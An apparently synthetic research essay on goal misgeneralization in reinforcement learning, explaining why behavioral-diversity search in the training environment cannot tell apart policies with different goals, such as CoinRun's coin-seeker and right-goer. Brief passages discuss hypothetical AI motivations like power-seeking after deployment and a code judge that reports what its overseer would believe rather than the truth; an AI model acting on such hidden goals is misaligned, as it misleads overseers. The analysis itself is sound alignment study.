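# Limits of behavioral diversity for telling apart policies with different goals

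## Policies, goals and the search for alternative solutions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. For most tasks, many different agents would do about equally well. Some differ only in style, as when two walking robots reach the same spot with different gaits. Others behave the same way throughout training but differently when the situation changes, because they were aiming for different outcomes all along. Several search methods collect diverse solutions to a single task. They are natural candidates for finding agents of this second kind, but their success depends on where and how they measure differences.

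### CoinRun

An agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, by which it picks an action from what it observes. The training environment is the set of situations the agent can meet in training, together with the probability of each. Researchers often call these situations levels. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a policy in a level as the average, over chance events, of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher value. The paper also uses "reward function" and "goal" as synonyms, so the designer's goal and any unintended one can be written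 in the same form.

A situation is off-distribution if the training environment never or almost never produces it. Training has little or no direct effect on what a policy does in such situations.

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could master levels they had never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, the coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends after at most 1,000 steps. Software generates each level from a number, so the number of levels is practically unlimited. The levels vary a great deal in difficulty, but the coin is always in the same place, at the far right.

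In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels with the coin at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal.

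In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test at scale, with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, before building an agent that does turn back for the coin. Their standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline that picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right reached it in 55.50%. The success rate alone would have been a poor guide to what the standard agent was doing, because an agent moving right often reaches the coin on the way. The 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

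### Goal misgeneralization

The name for this outcome is goal misgeneralization, and Armstrong and colleagues define it compactly. Let R be the intended reward function, E a set of training environments and E′ a set of new ones. Write πᴿ for a policy that maximizes expected reward under R. A policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some other reward function R′ such that

on E: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

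on E′: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ

In training, the best policies for R and R′ act the same way, and the policy acts as they do. In the new environments, the two best policies act differently, and the policy acts like the one for R′. In CoinRun, R gives a reward the first time the agent touches the coin, and R′ gives one the first time it reaches the right end of the level. R′ is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that is best served in training by the same behavior as the intended one.

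Requiring a match with πᴿ′ on the new environments is meant to distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a loss of competence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully around the obstacles despite repeated penalties, and only this second failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

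Read literally, though, the definition does not make this distinction. Any deterministic policy, even one that only stands still, is optimal for a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. So "there is some R′" has to mean some reasonably natural R′, and the definition needs a criterion for what counts as natural.

The ≈ sign means that R and R′ need not agree on every training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If levels with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a policy that always heads for the corner scores very close to the optimum. Because training never optimizes perfectly, it may well stop at that policy.

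### Why list the goals

A trained policy is one of many that training could have produced. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. In their account, which one training produces depends on inductive biases (the built-in leanings of the network and the algorithm toward some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. A developer who inspects one policy and finds that it seeks coins has therefore learned little about the policy that the next run will produce with a new random seed or a larger network.

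Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this worry formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. If the objectives also diverge badly somewhere outside those distributions, a training strategy that could output any agent capable on the training distributions could output one that misgeneralizes. The lemma shows only that this is possible, not how likely it is, and real training is more likely to produce some capable agents than others.

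Goal-level enumeration means listing policies that fit the same training task but pursue different goals. A developer could then look for levels on which these goals call for different behavior, and train or test on those levels. The list would also give some idea of how far the training task leaves the goal undetermined. It needs a rule for when two goals count as different, because doubling every reward changes the reward function but not the ranking of policies. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Reward functions that are interchangeable in every situation describe the same goal, while those that agree only in the situations observed so far are worth listing separately.

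People already use argument to list different motivations that would fit the same training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a learned reward model, and describes three kinds of motivation that would fit this training equally well. The agent might pursue reward, or its own continued influence, for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term aim and treat doing well in training as a means to it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives that together lead it to maximize reward. In deployment, an agent with the long-term aim can be expected to seek power, while one with the patchwork might do almost anything, including roughly what it did in training. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* makes a similar list for an imagined future system, with possible goals that include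 scoring highly on the training metric and gaining things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or resources.

These lists are useful, but they are not guaranteed to be complete, and they include no trained policies to test. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, although such reflection might be their main cause.

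A list of candidate goals may also be unnecessary. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict off-distribution preferences directly from the sequence of training tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary search for levels on which the current policy does badly, without knowing the proxy goal in advance. Their method assumes that the developer can train on the levels the adversary finds and that the reward is still correct on them. Where either assumption fails, knowing the candidate goals in advance looks considerably more valuable.

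Quality-diversity search is a natural candidate for producing the list as actual policies, because it collects solutions that are all good at the task but differ from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still treats as the canonical algorithm. MAP-Elites summarizes what each policy does in a short vector of numbers, the behavior descriptor, and divides the space of possible descriptors into cells. An archive holds at most one policy per cell. The algorithm repeatedly picks a policy from the archive, perturbs it (by adding random noise to its parameters, for instance), runs the result, and stores it if its cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower score. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) uses a precomputed archive of thousands of behaviors to let a damaged robot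 find, in under two minutes, a way of moving that still works. However, a coin-seeker and a right-goer would normally land in the same cell, because the run that yields the descriptor usually takes place in the training environment, where both make the same moves.

### Two senses of "goal"

So far "goal" has meant something one could read off a policy's conduct. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this behavioral sense precise. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer can describe a system as a device, with a mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, with a function that it optimizes. Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule to the observed trajectory:

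P(agent | trajectory) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the system's outputs averaged over all candidate goals, and M_device is the same quantity averaged over all candidate input-output mappings. A falling stone is classified as a device, because its parabolic path follows from Newton's laws but not from a desire to reach the ground. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is more naturally described as an agent, even when it runs without any look-ahead search, because the goal of winning at Go can be stated in one line, while the network's weights are a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

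Langosco and colleagues base their definition of goal misgeneralization on this. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low but the agent description predicts its trajectories better than the device description. This avoids the problem of the contrived reward functions above, provided that the prior gives them little weight. In a small gridworld where each square was a candidate goal, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one path and got stuck when the starting point moved. They acknowledge that the method does not scale: a useful prior over goals is hard to write down, and the computation soon becomes intractable. For CoinRun, they treat "go right" as a hypothesis and support it with further experiments.

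Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but its behavior would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

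This test is attractive, but it has an awkward consequence for trained policies. If we reverse the left and right controls after training, a frozen CoinRun network will still issue the same command for the same picture. Kenton and colleagues accept that, in general, the frozen policy is not an agent, while the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy. This is little help in comparing several policies from the same process. We can still change the world and see whether the behavior changes accordingly, because a frozen policy can respond to any change that shows up in its observations, such as a coin in a new place.

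The other sense of "goal" is representational. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns separate models of the current state, of how states follow one another, and of reward. At each step it generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predictions with the reward model. In such a system, a researcher can look for the goal in the reward model. Most policies in this literature, including the CoinRun agents, are model-free, meaning they learn to act without a separate module for prediction. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how much such networks plan implicitly. They also allow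 that a policy may have several goals at once, which jointly determine its behavior in new situations.

The two kinds of reading can disagree about a single agent. The CoinRun agents had a learned actor, which chose the moves, and a learned critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest near the end wall and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Judging by the critic, the goal was the wall. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before that point. A quantity inside a trained system can therefore look like the goal and still give the wrong prediction. This is not a planner ignoring its own goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, because the critic does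 not choose the moves.

The relevant evidence depends on which sense of "goal" one adopts. If a goal is a disposition, two policies that act alike in every possible environment have the same goal, even if their weights differ, and a researcher can tell "get the coin" from "go right" only on levels where they require different moves. If a goal is a representation, two policies could act alike everywhere and still have different goals. A researcher might in principle find the difference from weights and activations without leaving the training environment, but the policies may not contain any such representation.

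Here, "goal" means what a policy competently brings about across varied environments, written as a reward function. This is the behavioral sense of the word, and it applies unless a source uses the other. An internal representation is then a clue to that disposition and, like the high value the critic assigns to walls, must be checked against what the policy does.

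## What behavioral diversity measures record

Diversity methods usually have only a few runs of each policy in the training environment, and they record only part of the information in those runs. Some record a few statistics that an engineer chose. Others record the states a policy visits or its actions in a sample of states. The most thorough methods record how often each state and action occur together. Researchers have also compared policies by how well they play with one another's partners and by which parts of the input most affect their output.

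### Hand-made descriptors in an archive

A user of MAP-Elites supplies two functions of a policy's parameters x, a performance score f(x) and a behavior descriptor b(x). For the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, x has 36 numbers that set how the joints swing, and f is walking speed. The descriptor b records the share of time each of the six legs touches the ground. Each share takes one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them and kept the fastest gait it found for each.

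Suppose a slightly altered copy of a stored gait walks at 0.27 meters per second, with five legs on the ground half the time and the sixth a quarter of the time. The algorithm looks up the cell for those six fractions. If the cell is empty, the algorithm stores the new gait there. If the cell holds a gait that walks at 0.22, the new gait replaces it. If the gait in the cell walks at 0.27 or faster, the algorithm discards the new one, even if it moves the legs in an order that no stored gait uses, because the six fractions do not record order.

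*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* states that many different parameter settings, perhaps infinitely many, can map to the same cell, and calls the archive diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". The choice of dimensions mattered little for damage recovery, where the robot results were qualitatively the same with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63. This is less reassuring for someone trying to tell policies' goals apart. A user who already suspected a particular difference between policies could add a descriptor to measure it, but its value would still come from runs in the same simulator.

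### Predicting the policy from the states it visits

Hand-made descriptors need someone to guess in advance which differences are interesting. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, replaced the guess with a learned classifier. In their method, DIAYN, a single network π(a|s, z) represents a whole set of policies. The extra input z is an index that the algorithm draws at the start of each run and then holds fixed, so each value of z gives one policy, or "skill". A second network, the discriminator q(z|s), takes one state and outputs a probability for each skill that might have led there. The policies receive no task reward. At each step they receive instead

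r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z in the first place. With five equally likely skills, a state that identifies the skill with certainty earns log 5 ≈ 1.61, and a state that gives no information about it earns 0. Training improves both networks together, so the policies come to visit revealing states while the discriminator gets better at reading them.

A small but consistent difference in the states the skills visit would earn this reward. To make the skills differ more, Eysenbach and colleagues also reward each one for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognizable. They prove that in simple gridworlds, the unique optimum divides the states evenly among the skills.

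"Diversity Is All You Need" distinguishes skills by states rather than actions because an outside observer cannot see an action that has no effect on the environment. For example, if a robot arm grips a cup and the cup stays still, the observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping. Two policies that visit the same states therefore count as the same skill under this measure, even if their actions differ.

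Without a task reward, DIAYN produces some skills that happen to solve a task and many that do not. The skills of a simulated running robot included flips and falling over. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, turned the idea into a search for different solutions to one task. Their method, SMERL, gives a policy the reward

r_SMERL = r + α · 1[R(π) ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z))

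Here r is the task reward, α sets the size of the diversity bonus, and the bracket equals 1 if the policy's return R(π) comes within ε of the best return R*, and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent on the task and use its highest return as R*. A policy therefore gets the diversity bonus only if it solves the task.

Kumar and colleagues describe the aim as covering the space of policies with near-optimal return in training. This is close to what goal-level enumeration requires, since a complete list of those policies would include every competent proxy-seeker. But the bonus measures only how well the states visited in training identify z, so two policies that follow the same paths in training earn no bonus for being different.

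### Actions on a list of states

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare actions directly. They take a list of states, record what each policy does in every one of them, and join these actions into a single vector φ(θ), where θ is the policy's parameters. The similarity of two policies i and j is

kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖φ(θᵢ) − φ(θⱼ)‖² / 2l²)

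where l sets the scale. It equals 1 if the two vectors are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For a population of M policies, these similarities fill an M × M matrix K, and the diversity of the population is its determinant:

Div = det K

For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², so a similarity of 0.9 gives a diversity of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. For three, it is 1 − k₁₂² − k₁₃² − k₂₃² + 2k₁₂k₁₃k₂₃. If any two policies in a population have the same vector, two rows of K are identical and the determinant is zero, however different the other policies are. This happened to Jiang, Piao and colleagues (2024) in *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* because their training scheme sometimes copies a strong policy over a weak one. They blend K with the identity matrix to keep the determinant above zero.

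Parker-Holder and colleagues' algorithm, DvD, maximizes the sum of the policies' returns plus λ · Div, switching λ between 0 and 0.5 depending on which value has tended to improve reward. They prove that, for a finite problem with at least M optimal policies, there is some λ above zero for which only populations of M distinct optimal policies maximize this combined objective.

A four-state example shows the reason for preferring the determinant to an average distance. An agent moves left, down or right from the start, then chooses among the same three moves once more. If −1, 0 and 1 stand for left, down and right, the five optimal sequences are (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The determinant for a population of five successful agents is above zero only if each agent follows a different sequence. The sum of pairwise distances, by contrast, rises from 19.3 to 20.5 if the agent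 following (0, 0) switches to one of the other four sequences. The example also shows how easily a comparison can omit unvisited states. A full policy assigns a move to each of the four states, but these vectors have only two entries, one for the start and one for the state that comes next.

The list of states could include anything, even pictures from levels the policies have never played, which would make an action vector sensitive to off-distribution differences that a record of visited states cannot contain. Parker-Holder and colleagues, however, drew 20 states at random from those the population had seen in the previous iteration, and periodically drew a new set. A second version of the algorithm used the states in the current training batch. They also tried other numbers of states and two other ways of selecting them, and found little effect on performance. But all the selections came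 from states the policies had already seen, and performance was measured by reward on the training task. The result is therefore good evidence that the optimizer is robust to the choice of states, but hardly any evidence that the choice is unimportant for telling policies apart.

DvD works well for exploration. In one task, a point has to reach a goal behind a wall, and its reward rises as it gets closer to the goal, which can lead a learner to head straight for the wall. DvD got around the wall with all ten random seeds, while plain evolution strategies and an older novelty-based method failed. On a simulated humanoid, DvD's median best agent scored 6,091, compared with 5,727 for a single learner and 5,654 for a population of five without the diversity term.

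Another of their experiments is more relevant to goals. They rewarded simulated robots for running either forward or backward, and a population of three policies learned both. These policies arguably had different goals. However, running forward and running backward look different in training, so the action vectors could separate them.

### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure combines states and actions. It is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, write it as

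ρ^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a | π)

where the sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. With γ = 0.9, the successive steps have weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1, so ρ^π is a probability distribution. A policy's expected return is the average reward under this distribution divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return for any reward on state-action pairs in that environment.

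Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, divide the space of states and actions into 501 regions and run each policy once. The share of steps that falls in each region is the policy's behavior descriptor in a MAP-Elites archive. On a maze task in which a greedy agent gets stuck behind a wall, the archive produced a solution in all 10 trials, as did an archive that used a hand-made descriptor, the agent's final position. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never solved the maze.

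The most useful control assigned policies to archive cells at random, so the descriptor carried no information. This archive solved the maze in 2 of 10 trials, which suggests that the descriptor helps on that task. But on a task where a four-legged robot must walk around a trap, random assignment also succeeded in all 10 trials, so such results are partly due to simply keeping a population of policies.

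AutoQD avoids fixed regions by measuring a distance between occupancy measures, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One chooses a feature map φ, which turns each state-action pair into a vector, averages the vectors under each distribution, and takes the length of the difference:

MMD(ρ¹, ρ²) = ‖E_ρ¹[φ(s, a)] − E_ρ²[φ(s, a)]‖

For a suitable φ with infinitely many components, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. AutoQD approximates that φ with 100 random cosine functions of the state and action. It runs each policy n = 5 times and computes

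ψ^π = (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜʲ, aₜʲ)

where j numbers the runs. The distance between two policies is then

‖ψ^π₁ − ψ^π₂‖ ≈ MMD(ρ^π₁, ρ^π₂)

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the approximation becomes accurate as the number of runs and of cosine functions grows. With only five runs, however, their bound on the probability of even the largest possible error exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the experiments. With so few runs, the case for the measure rests on its empirical performance.

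A grid over 100 dimensions would have too many cells, so AutoQD projects ψ onto the four directions in which the archived policies vary most, with extra weight on policies that score well. Dividing each direction into ten gives 10,000 cells. The rule for replacing a policy is looser than in the original MAP-Elites. Each cell has a threshold t, and a new policy with score f enters the cell if f > t, after which t becomes 0.99t + 0.01f. If t starts at 0, a first policy that scores 1,000 raises t only to 10, so a later policy that scores 500 can replace the first.

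On six standard control tasks, AutoQD had the highest total score even when Hedayatian and Nikolaidis sorted every method's policies by hand-made descriptors. For a four-legged robot, AutoQD's total was 3.6 million, compared with 1.8 million for a search that used those descriptors from the start. They also report that the effective number of distinct policies on this task was 72 for AutoQD and 1.0 for DvD. This second comparison is somewhat weaker evidence, because it measures similarity with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD optimizes and the DvD population had only ten members.

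The learned descriptor can also capture the wrong kind of variety. On a two-legged walker, AutoQD mostly captured differences in how the lowest joints move and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

### What the correspondence with policies covers

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis call occupancy measures "a complete characterization of policy behavior" because, under standard assumptions, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. If this held without restriction, a diversity method built on occupancy measures could in principle separate any two policies, including one that seeks the coin and one that goes right.

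The share of time a policy spends in state s is the sum of ρ(s, a) over all actions. Multiplying that share by the probability of taking action a in s gives ρ(s, a) back. We can therefore recover the policy by division:

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

If the occupancy measure ρ is 0.06 for "left" and 0.14 for "right" in some state, the policy goes left there 0.06/(0.06 + 0.14) = 30% of the time. In a state the policy never reaches, ρ(s, a) is zero for every action, so the same calculation gives 0/0. The policy could specify any action there without changing ρ.

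Many policies can share one occupancy measure. Suppose an agent always turns left at a fork, so it never enters the right-hand branch. If that branch has ten squares with four possible moves in each, then 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, just over a million, have the same occupancy measure. Feiden and Garcke acknowledge that the occupancy measure fixes the policy only "when disregarding unreachable states". They consider this restriction reasonable because they want to capture differences that an observer could see, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

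The exception disappears if every state has some chance of being visited, for instance because episodes can start anywhere. But this covers only the states of that one environment. The probabilities in the definition of ρ depend on where episodes start and how the environment responds to actions, so the same policy has a different occupancy measure in a different environment. CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place have no entries in the training occupancy measure, so no diversity measure computed from it can separate policies whose goals lead to different behavior only on those levels.

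Differences in situations that are possible but rare are also hard to detect. If two occupancy measures agree on all but a share ε of their total, the exact MMD between them is at most √2 · ε. A difference confined to 0.1% of a policy's experience therefore gives a distance of at most about 0.0014, on a scale that runs up to 1.41. AutoQD then estimates this distance from five runs, keeps four directions out of a hundred, and divides each into ten intervals. The exact occupancy measure is complete, but the descriptor used to select policies for the archive retains little of that completeness.

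### Adapting to damage and changed dynamics

These limits don't make the methods poor at their intended purpose, which for most of them is robustness. If the environment changes after training, one of the stored policies may still work, and trying them out is much faster than learning from scratch.

The walking robot is the best-known case. After damage, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the actual speed, and adjusts its predictions for similar gaits. It repeats this until a tested gait exceeds 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. *Robots that can adapt like animals* reports that adapting to a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, or to two missing legs, took a median of about 66 seconds and eight trials. The resulting gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.03 to 0.05 under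 the same damage.

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots with obstacles in the way, forces on a joint and failing motors. They trained five policies in the unchanged environment, ran each once in the changed one and kept the best. SMERL did as well as or better than both a single ordinary policy and five policies trained without the diversity bonus, though with large disturbances nearly everything failed. The returns of the individual policies show where the benefit comes from (less negative is better):

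| Force on a joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

Policy 5 is the best in training but second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3 is the worst in training but by far the best at a force of 500, so anyone who had kept only Policy 5 would have lost the best policy for that force.

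Kumar and colleagues also specify which changed environments their theory covers. The best policy for the changed environment must score within ε of the optimum in the training environment and produce the same distribution of trajectories in both. A blocked path meets these conditions because the detour was already available in training and its trajectory stays the same after the change. Moving the CoinRun coin violates the second condition, because a coin-seeker then takes a different path from the one it took in training.

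Hedayatian and Nikolaidis ran a similar test with a two-legged walker, varying the friction of the ground and the mass of the robot. They scored each method by the area under its best policy's performance curve. AutoQD scored 1,430 for friction and 296 for mass. The runners-up, which both learn their descriptors with neural networks, scored 1,309 and 272, and SMERL scored 496 and 71. AutoQD's average policy did worse than those of some other methods, so its advantage came from a minority of unusually adaptable policies.

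Derek and Isola report the largest gain in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*. They reward policies for having different action probabilities in the same states. Their agents live in a grid world where they must find food to survive. In one altered version, food is rich but slow to return, so an agent has to ration it. A search through the trained population, using 200 episodes and no further training, found policies that survived 158 steps on average. An ordinary agent survived 28.5 steps, or 55.2 after 2,000 episodes of additional training.

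Derek and Isola attribute this to the abundance of food in the original world. An agent there could favor any direction, or eat at almost any level of health, without losing much reward, and the diversity term spread the policies across those options. The successful rationer waits until its health is very low before it eats. Some policies learned to move up when their health was high and down when it was low. Training included both high and low health, so the diversity term could reward this difference in behavior.

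## Why diversity in the training environment cannot separate goals

The food-rationing policy appeared because the original world already contained the situations in which it acts differently. Some pairs of goals, such as getting the coin and going right in CoinRun, never lead to different actions in training. A grid small enough to check by hand shows the problem, and a short proof extends the result to any environment.

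### Ten policies and five routes

The grid has two rows of five squares, labeled U1 to U5 in the upper row and L1 to L5 in the lower row, from left to right. In training, the agent always starts at U1 and the coin always lies at L5, the lower right corner. Touching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Later rewards count for less, so only the shortest routes are optimal. Each takes four moves right and one move down. The downward move can come in any of the five columns, so there are five optimal routes.

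The agent sees its own position and the coin's. Wherever the coin is, a coin-seeker takes a shortest route to it, and a corner-seeker takes a shortest route to the lower right corner. Each has five versions, one per route, and all ten policies earn the maximum in training. We assume that a coin-seeker and a corner-seeker with the same route also make the same moves from squares off that route when the coin is at L5.

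Total variation distance compares two policies by the share of moves each spends on each state-action pair. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A policy that goes down first uses the pairs (U1, down), (L1, right), (L2, right), (L3, right) and (L4, right). One that goes down last uses (U1, right), (U2, right), (U3, right), (U4, right) and (U5, down). These routes share no pairs, so two coin-seekers that follow them are at distance 1. For routes that go down in columns j and k, with j ≠ k, the distance is (1 + |j − k|)/5, so even routes that go down in adjacent columns are 0.4 apart. A coin-seeker and a corner-seeker that both go down first are at distance 0, despite their different goals.

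If the agent starts at L3, in the middle of the lower row, and the coin is at L1, every coin-seeker goes left and every corner-seeker goes right.

| Pair of policies | Same goal? | Distance in training | Distance in the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker down first, coin-seeker down last | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-seeker down first, corner-seeker down first | No | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-seeker down first, corner-seeker down last | No | 1 | 1 |

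The training measure groups together policies with different goals and separates policies that share a goal but differ in style. An archive with one cell per route has room for five of the ten policies. Each cell could hold a policy with either goal, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible full archives, all with the same descriptors and scores. Two of the 32 contain only one goal, but such archives need not be rare. If 90% of the policies that the search finds are corner-seekers, and the cells fill independently, all five cells hold corner-seekers 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

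A larger archive doesn't help separate goals. A 5-by-5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, so a search there could fill 70 archive cells with policies that all seek the same corner. The number of occupied cells is a count of routes, so it can grow even if the search finds no new goals.

### From the same moves to the same descriptor

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability under a policy π is

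P^π(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

where μ is the distribution of starting states, including the choice of level, and P describes how the environment responds to actions. The policy enters only through the factors π(a|s).

Suppose a second policy π′ has the same action probabilities as π in every state that π reaches in training. Both policies start from μ and choose each action with the same probability in each starting state. The environment responds in the same way, so the distribution of the second state is also the same. Every such second state is one that π reaches, so the policies agree there too, and the argument repeats until the end of the episode. The two policies therefore produce every trajectory with the same probability. This also means π′ reaches no states that π doesn't, so the assumption doesn't need to cover any others. For policies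 with memory, the proof still works if "state" includes everything the agent has observed so far.

Any descriptor computed from the trajectories then has the same distribution for both policies. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) states for total variation. Applying the same procedure, even a random one, to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them, so a distance of zero stays zero. The result covers foot-contact fractions, the output of a discriminator, AutoQD's embedding and any future descriptor that takes only training runs as input. It also covers the score, since rewards depend on states and actions.

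The archive therefore has no basis for keeping both policies. In MAP-Elites, a tie does not displace the stored policy, so the first one added stays. The looser rule in Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's AutoQD may admit the second policy, but only by replacing the first. If runs are random, the two policies might land in neighboring cells by luck. But two copies of one policy could do the same, so finding both in the archive would not be evidence about their goals.

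DvD compares the actions that policies take on a list of states, so it does not rely on trajectories alone. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that if the list covers every state of a finite problem, two action vectors are equal exactly when the policies are equal. Here the finite problem is the training problem, so equal vectors show only that the policies match on training states. In the grid, these states are the squares with the coin at L5, and the down-first coin-seeker and the down-first corner-seeker take the same action on all of them. A population that contains both therefore has a determinant of zero. The theorem that the best population consists of distinct optimal policies still holds, but five coin-seekers that take five different routes satisfy it.

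The proof does not cover measures that use the network's weights or activations, or its responses to pictures from outside training.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for behavioral tests of AI systems, states that a metric fails to identify a property if two policies can have the same value on the metric but differ in the property. The paper recommends analyzing trajectories because success rates do not show how an agent succeeds. In the grid, all ten policies succeed every time, but their trajectories identify the routes they took. Trajectories can identify the policies' goals only if some of them come from outside training. Someone trying to infer a reward function from the training runs would face the same obstacle, since both goals explain the runs equally well.

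Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that gives a policy for each possible change to the environment. On this definition, the coin-seeker and the corner-seeker are two maps that give the same policy for the training environment. Their impossibility result assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are fully capable in training. A diversity bonus removes some of this indifference by favoring new routes over old ones. But it doesn't favor either of two goals served by the same route, so the policy in any cell may still have the wrong goal.

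One example is a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both a policy that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, and such code is missing from the training data because the engineer couldn't label it correctly.

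We might be able to infer more from a policy's behavior if we make stronger assumptions about the policy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and they derive bounds on what it will do in new environments. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioral data alone. However, Friedl and colleagues observe that the analysis considers only proxy goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended goal when the environment changes. The corner goal may not meet this condition once the coin can be anywhere.

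### Exploration reaches more states

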